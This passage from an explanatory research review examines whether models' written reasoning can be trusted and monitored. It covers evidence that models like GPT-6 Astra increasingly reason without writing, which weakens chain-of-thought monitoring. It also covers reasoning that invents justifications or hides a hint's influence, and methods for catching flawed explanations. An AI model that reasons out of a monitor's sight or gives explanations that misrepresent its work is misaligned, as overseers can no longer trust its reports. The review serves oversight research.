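The argument depends on a limit on how much reasoning models can do without writing it down, and that limit has risen quickly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower *perplexity*, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Developers already try to lower perplexity, so they may be unintentionally reducing the need for written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought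 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers more evidence for the link and argues that it is consistent.

OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. One possible example is a *looped* model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, so it can complete more dependent steps before it writes. Looping would directly weaken the second step of the argument. draganover cites reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a looped model.

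The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, found a large rise in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

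Other researchers measure the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes, and found that the horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then put Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. An increase from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 is about 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, which would have taken two to four years at the earlier rate, but both models came out in 2026.

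The Astra estimate is rough because the model solved nearly every problem in the test set. To get a figure, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* had to assume that Astra would fail every problem in some additional, much longer tests.

The time a person needs is also an imperfect guide to how many steps a model must take. A student may spend half an hour deriving a result that a model has memorized. But memorization can't explain all of the improvement, since Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that require many sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups.

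The argument still applies to problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, but these findings mean that there are now fewer such problems. A reviewer can no longer assume that a model needed its written reasoning just because a person would have needed pen and paper.

### Necessary text can mislead, and partial text can help

Suppose a model works through the clinic's 60 days and writes, "Day 12: the clinic closed early, so 5 patients are left." The model needs the 5 to calculate day 13. If someone changes it to 8, the final answer may change too. But the model may have invented the early closing to explain a number it had worked out some other way. The answer would then depend on the sentence even though the reason it gives is false.

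The answer may also originate in something that came before the written reasoning, such as a hint that influences the reasoning but is never mentioned in it. Cutting or altering that reasoning would show that it affected the answer, but not that the hint had influenced the reasoning.

Readers can also misjudge which parts of the reasoning affected the answer. Scalena and colleagues found that long passages of rechecking, which make an answer look well tested, often came after the answer had settled and did little to change it. A correct check is still a good argument for the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model would have changed its answer if the check had failed.

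Conversely, reasoning can be useful to a reviewer even if it leaves out much of what the model did. To tell whether a model used a forbidden shortcut, a reviewer needs only a sign of the shortcut, not a full account of the computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected bad behaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, although this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful as models change.

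Li, Ma and colleagues argue that researchers need separate evidence for whether reasoning reflects a model's computation and for whether it helps a reviewer. In one of their experiments, models looked for security flaws in code. They found an internal signal linked to one model's statements that it had identified a flaw. Suppressing that signal changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random signals changed 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated step was connected to the verdict. But a panel of model judges, given the reasoning and a reference answer, graded the analyses less accurately than if it had called every one correct.

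In the other experiment, a monitor that read the model's reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from a supposed authority, although the researchers couldn't find a compact mechanism behind the changes. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. A test of whether the reasoning helps should always include a reviewer who doesn't see it.

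### Reviewing an easy item and a hard one

Before relying on a paired review, a reviewer can ask the model the same question several times with written reasoning turned off. If the model answers 16 to the question about the nurse every time, it can reach that answer without writing out its reasoning. A correct explanation would then pass both reviews but give almost no evidence of how the model reached its answer.

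Suppose the model gets 95% of questions like the 60-day one right with written reasoning and 5% without it. Then at least 90/95 of its right answers, or about 95%, required writing. If its reasoning on the 60-day question passes both reviews, that reasoning is much more likely to have contributed to the answer than the explanation of the nurse's total was. If the model could get 90% right without writing, the minimum would be only 5/95, or about 5%.

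When a model gets a hard item wrong, the reviewer can look for the first false step, correct it and let the model continue from there. If the model reaches the right answer, and usually fails when it continues from the uncorrected step, the mistake probably contributed to the failure. If it still gives the wrong answer, a later step may also be wrong, or the model may have stated an answer different from the one its steps reached, as Claude did in Rao's experiments.

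Reviewers should also examine hard questions that the model answers correctly even though its written reasoning doesn't support the answer. The model may have done the missing steps without writing them down, remembered the answer, or copied it from somewhere. Asking again without written reasoning can help distinguish these cases. Reviewers should repeat this test for each new model, because a question that GPT-5.5 could answer only with written reasoning may be one that GPT-6 Astra can answer without it.

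## Whether reviewers can recognise a flawed explanation

A paired review is only as good as the person or model doing it. The reviewer can pass a flawed explanation or reject a sound one, and how much these mistakes matter depends partly on how common flawed explanations are.

### How reviewers' errors add up

Suppose 20% of explanations are flawed, and a reviewer flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, 200 are flawed, and the reviewer flags 160 of them and passes 40. Of the 800 sound ones, the reviewer flags 80 and passes 720. So two-thirds of the flagged explanations (160 of 240) are flawed, as are about 5% of the passed ones (40 of 760).

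More generally, let *f* be the share of explanations that are flawed, *h* the share of flawed ones that the reviewer catches, and *a* the share of sound ones that the reviewer flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are right = *fh* / [*fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*]

share of passed explanations that are flawed = *f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

The share of flawed explanations varies a lot in practice. Even among right answers, the studies of unsound reasoning described earlier put it anywhere from 8% to 69%. The same reviewer gives very different results at different rates:

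| Explanations that are flawed | Flags that are right | Passed explanations that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 70% | 95% | 34% |

As with METR's clue detector, most flags are false alarms when flaws are rare. When flaws are common, flags are usually correct, but a pass is only weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

A second reviewer helps if the two make their mistakes independently. When 20% of explanations are flawed, rejecting only the ones that both reviewers flag means that 94% of rejections are correct, but 8% of the explanations that pass are flawed. Rejecting every explanation that either reviewer flags lowers that 8% to about 1%, but then only 56% of rejections are correct.

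### Models that judge their own deliberate mistakes

Measuring how many flaws a reviewer catches requires explanations with known flaws. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write such explanations. They told each model to answer a question correctly but explain the answer incorrectly, without hinting that anything was wrong. In their sample response, the answer to 2 + 2 was 4, but the explanation was that adding 2 and 2 makes five. In a separate prompt, they then asked each model whether its own response had the right answer but incorrect or misleading reasoning.

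The expected reply was "yes", and a model that guessed would give it half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore rescaled the share of expected replies, *p*, as (*p* − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. The models averaged 0.58, so they gave the expected reply 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00, and GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as guessing.

GPT-5's score doesn't show that it is a bad judge, because the explanations it wrote may not have been flawed. If GPT-5 wrote a sound explanation despite the instruction, "no" was the right reply, but the test counted it as a failure. Some models do resist such instructions. GPT-5.2, for example, openly refused to give a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded open refusals from the scores, but they would still have scored a model that wrote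 a sound explanation without saying so.

Their check on the writing doesn't settle whether the explanations meant to be flawed really were. They had GPT-5 Pro inspect 200 responses for format and told it to ignore whether the content was correct. They also read 20 responses themselves and found that all 20 followed the instructions. But the study had 12 kinds of test, so perhaps only one or two of those 20 were wrong explanations of right answers. To separate the two kinds of failure, someone would have to confirm that each explanation is flawed before the judge sees it.

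GPT-4o's perfect score is also hard to interpret. Because "yes" was always the expected reply, a model that agreed with everything would have scored 1.00. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency. Asking the same question about sound explanations as well would show whether a model always answers "yes".

In a related test, the models had to give a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise the reasoning as incomplete. They averaged −0.08, again close to guessing. The example in the prompt may have contributed to the low score. Its question was which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the reason labelled incomplete was that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. That reason is in fact complete, because it rules out the other three options and any number below 25 that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 must be prime (unless it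 is 1). If the people who design a test can misjudge whether an explanation is complete, a judge's disagreement with them is weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the models' average scores across all 12 tests, which they call self-consistency, with how often the models repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Going from chance-level to perfect self-consistency corresponded to about three times the odds of repeating a mistake.

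This link held only between models. Within a single model, the medical concepts it handled more consistently were not measurably more prone to mistakes. With ten models, some other difference between them could easily produce the pattern. For example, a weaker model that answers yes too readily would look self-consistent and might also make more clinical errors. The result is still a reason not to choose a model to check its own work just because it is self-consistent.

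### Noticing an error but forgiving it

A judge can also find a flaw and give it too little weight. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to mark 224 student answers from high-school mathematics exams. The models had a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme.

One student wrote 2 sin 2*x* where the correct simplification was sin 2*x*, then used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a major error but gave 11 marks out of 14, including credit for later steps that followed from the mistake, while the expert gave 2. Another student claimed that a sequence was geometric after checking only the first few terms, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults but gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

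Mao and colleagues chose these examples because the gaps were large, but the models' marks differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26% to 49% of the answers, depending on the model. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none of the marks differed by that much, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring it raised its share of differences of two points or more from 29% to 35%.

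The models did better when they marked small language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini's share of large differences fell to 13%, although DeepSeek-V3.2's was still 43%. These figures are more relevant to reviewing models' explanations than the figures for students' work are.

Part of the disagreement was about marking policy. Of Gemini's 64 large differences on the students' answers, 26 were mainly about how heavily to penalise an error. Giving credit for good work after an early slip is reasonable in an exam, but it doesn't suit a review of an explanation. If the answer depends on a false step, the explanation is unsound, however good the remaining steps are. A judge's list of errors may therefore be more useful than its overall score. Whoever runs the review can have the judge name each false step and say whether the answer depends on it, then apply a fixed rule to the list.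 (The order of verdict and critique can also affect the result, as Zhang and colleagues found.)

### Flawed reasoning that reads normally

Some flaws leave the form of an explanation almost unchanged. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, with and without a red herring. This was a short passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. A model judge with the worked solutions graded the responses. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were as follows:

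| Share of responses | Without the red herring | With the red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contained an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer followed from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The last row is close to the first paired review. A reviewer who ran only that review would have rejected about 14% of responses without the red herring and 15% with it, while the share without correct reasoning rose from 42% to 54%. The second paired review, with the ground-truth value, would do better.

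The models' own difficulty ratings gave little sign that a red herring made problems harder. They rated the problems with a red herring as slightly easier than the originals, though that difference could be due to chance. With a red herring added, models that reason by default lost 11 percentage points of accuracy, not significantly less than the 14 points lost by models with no reasoning mode.

Akimitsu concludes that detecting a flawed explanation requires something outside the response, such as an answer key, an independent solver or an altered version of the problem. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it didn't test reviewers who looked for errors without the solution. An economist who read the problem carefully might notice that the derivation used an irrelevant passage. The experiment does show that checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning would miss most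 of the damage.

People who rely on explanations face the same problem. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained confidence but hardly any accuracy. They were predicting the model's other answers, however, so their results don't show how often people accept a wrong answer because its explanation sounds good. In the example with 200 flawed explanations, if fluent writing reduced the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 50%, flawed explanations would rise from 5% to 12% of those the reviewer passed.

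### How often expert reviewers agree

All these catch rates assume that someone can say which explanations are flawed, but careful human reviewers often disagree. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) asked models to reconcile pairs of statements that seemed to conflict, such as "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday". One good explanation is that she buys it for her colleagues. An explanation succeeded if it was compatible with the first statement and, together with it, made the second very likely. This test is similar to asking whether an explanation supports a value.

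Two of the researchers independently judged 104 explanations and agreed on 79, or 76%. Many of those agreements could have happened by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement was 76%, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58%.

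The model judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with each of the two researchers (kappas of 0.37 and 0.39) almost as well as they agreed with each other. On the 79 explanations where the researchers agreed, it matched them 82% of the time. This excludes the 25 explanations they disagreed on, which were probably the hardest. So a judge can be about as good as a second person and still get nearly a fifth of the clearer cases wrong.

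Legal reasoning also needs careful definitions. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four legal experts worked through 12 pilot decisions in several rounds before they settled on guidelines, including a more precise account of when a passage "supports" a conclusion. The main study used ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two automatic techniques picked out the passages behind a model's prediction, and one expert judged whether each set of passages supported the finding and was enough to reach it.

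The expert found that seven of the ten sets from one technique, and nine of the ten from the other, failed on both counts. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". Three language models then judged the same sets, along with ten sets that another lawyer had chosen. Their agreement with the expert, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the model, prompt and question. These estimates are rough because there were only 30 sets, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest kappa runs from 0.05 to 0.71.

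The low agreement may reflect errors by the models or the standards of this particular expert. Having a second expert judge the same sets would help show which. The fragments were also much harder to follow than full sentences, so model judges may do better on ordinary explanations.

Agreement was higher among programmers. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged 1,756 explanations of how to fix a bug and agreed with a kappa of 0.78. They could see the developer's fix, the bug report and the tests the program had failed. These materials probably helped them agree, although explanations of code may also be easier to judge than legal arguments.

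### Whether knowing the right answer helps

Knowing the right answer can help a reviewer decide which explanations to check more closely. If an explanation leads to 18 patients and the right answer is 16, at least one step must be false, missing or invalid. The reviewer learns much less if the explanation leads to 16.

Knowing the answer could also make a reviewer lenient. In Mao's study, one student gave the right area for a triangle but didn't show how the side lengths followed from the equations. Gemini treated the algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, models scored 0.58 at recognising wrong reasoning behind a right answer, but 0.79 when the answer was also wrong. But the second task may be easier, since a wrong answer strongly suggests that the reasoning is wrong too.

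In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in a pilot study. Four models looked for faulty steps in worked solutions, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it. The study used 200 solutions for each of three broad kinds of fault: redundant steps, invalid logic, and problems such as missing conditions.

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the correct answer made no significant difference. In the twelfth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better on redundant steps, but the effect was negligible. On solutions with invalid logic, the rate at which the models found the first error rose or fell by at most three percentage points.

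This suggests that giving a model judge the answer won't improve its accuracy much. The answer could still make the judge more lenient, because accuracy can stay the same while the types of error change. In the earlier example, the reviewer judged 880 of 1,000 explanations correctly, catching 160 flawed ones and passing 720 sound ones. Suppose knowing the answer made the reviewer more lenient, so it caught only 120 flawed explanations but passed 760 sound ones. It would still be right 880 times, but nearly 10% of the explanations it passed would be flawed, up from about 5%.

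A better test would report missed flaws and false alarms separately, and split each by whether the solution's final answer was right. If reviewers are too lenient, they should miss flaws mainly in solutions with right answers.

Until there is such a test, a reviewer can work in two stages. The reviewer first marks any doubtful steps without knowing the right answer, then sees the answer and checks the explanation again. The reviewer can now add marks, but can remove one only by explaining why the step is valid. This lets the reviewer use the answer to find errors, but not to excuse a bad step just because the conclusion is right.

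### Using a separate model as the verifier

One remedy is to have a different model check the explanation. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, did this for explanations of simpler prediction systems. They first used standard techniques to measure what influenced a system's predictions, such as how much each of ten personal details affected predictions of income. One language model turned those measurements into prose. A second compared the prose with the measurements and accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the first model used the second's feedback to try again.

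The researchers used different models to write and verify the explanations, to reduce shared mistakes. The best pair was gpt-oss-20b as the writer and Qwen3-30B as the verifier. People judged 209 of the writer's 940 explanations (22%) to be faulty. The verifier judged 95.2% of the explanations correctly, with an F1 of 96.9%.

Those two scores imply that the verifier misjudged about 45 explanations, rejecting about 18 of the 731 good ones and accepting about 27 of the 209 faulty ones. So just under 4% of the 740 accepted explanations were faulty, compared with 22% without a verifier.

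Models differed in how well they verified explanations, and those that wrote better explanations weren't necessarily better verifiers. Qwen3-30B was the best verifier but the worst writer, with 41% of its own explanations faulty. DeepSeek-R1-14B tended to accept faulty explanations, so Mermigkis and colleagues left it out of their later verification tests.

This task was also easier than most reviews of explanations, because the verifier had the measurements. It could see, for example, that the explanation put the second most important detail first. When a language model explains its own answer, a verifier usually has no such record to compare with the explanation. It can still check the facts and the logic, but it has to rely more on its own knowledge, which may have the same gaps as the writer's.

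### Altering the problem and asking again

Another remedy doesn't require a reviewer who knows the right answer. Nguyen Tung and colleagues developed a method called MetaReJ for models that repair faulty programs and explain their repairs. It tests whether a model can keep its story straight when the program changes:

1. Take the original faulty program, along with the model's repair and explanation.
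2. Make five variants that behave the same way and so have the same bug, and five that behave differently. Run them to confirm that the first five fail the same tests as the original and the other five fail different ones.
3. Ask the model to explain how to fix each variant, with its original repair as context.
4. Ask the same model whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. It should say yes for the five equivalent variants and no for the other five.
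5. Count each wrong reply as 1 and each "not sure" as 0.5. If the total is more than half the number of replies, flag the original explanation as incorrect.

The same idea would work for the nurse example. "Two patients missed their appointments" is equivalent to "two patients did not come", but "two extra patients came" makes it a different problem. An explanation that adds 2 would fit the changed problem. If a model labels that explanation as fitting the original too, the label contradicts any explanation in which the model subtracts 2.

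In one of the software cases, a program returned stored text without first checking that any existed. The repair system ThinkRepair wrongly identified the return itself as the fault, and its repair passed every available test but was incorrect. When the researchers applied their method, ThinkRepair rejected an explanation from an equivalent variant and accepted one from a different bug, so the method flagged ThinkRepair's original explanation.

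People had judged 1,217 of the 1,756 explanations (69%) to be incorrect. Nguyen Tung and colleagues report that, averaged over three repair systems, 92% of the explanations the method flagged were incorrect, and that it caught 64% of all the incorrect ones. The 92% may be slightly too high. They report 91% for one system, MORepair, but their other figures for it imply 86%, which would lower the average to about 90%.

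A pass is much less informative. Based on each system's catch and false-alarm rates, the method passed about 890 explanations, of which about 440 were incorrect, so an explanation that passes is about as likely to be wrong as right. This is mainly because so many explanations were wrong to begin with, as in the 70% row of the earlier table.

The researchers acknowledge that the method can also miss a mistaken explanation if the model defends it consistently. It can also miss one from a model that says yes to everything, because that model would get exactly half the replies wrong and the method flags only scores above half. Using both kinds of variant still matters. With only the equivalent ones, the method caught just 11% to 31% of incorrect explanations. With only the different ones, it caught more but wrongly flagged 55% to 91% of correct ones.

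Using Claude Opus 4.5 as an outside judge in step 4, in place of the original model, lowered overall performance for all three systems. This doesn't conflict with the good results from a separate verifier, which compares an explanation with evidence. This method is meant to find contradictions in one model's beliefs, and another model's replies can't reveal those directly.

For each explanation, the method needs 20 model calls, ten to write new explanations and ten to check them, and it used about 32,000 tokens in the experiments. It also depends on variants whose effects are known. Running two versions of a program can confirm that they fail the same tests, but there is no similar check that two versions of a moral dilemma raise the same considerations. Where the variants are reliable, a reviewer can use the method to discard many bad explanations early, but someone still has to read the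 ones that pass.
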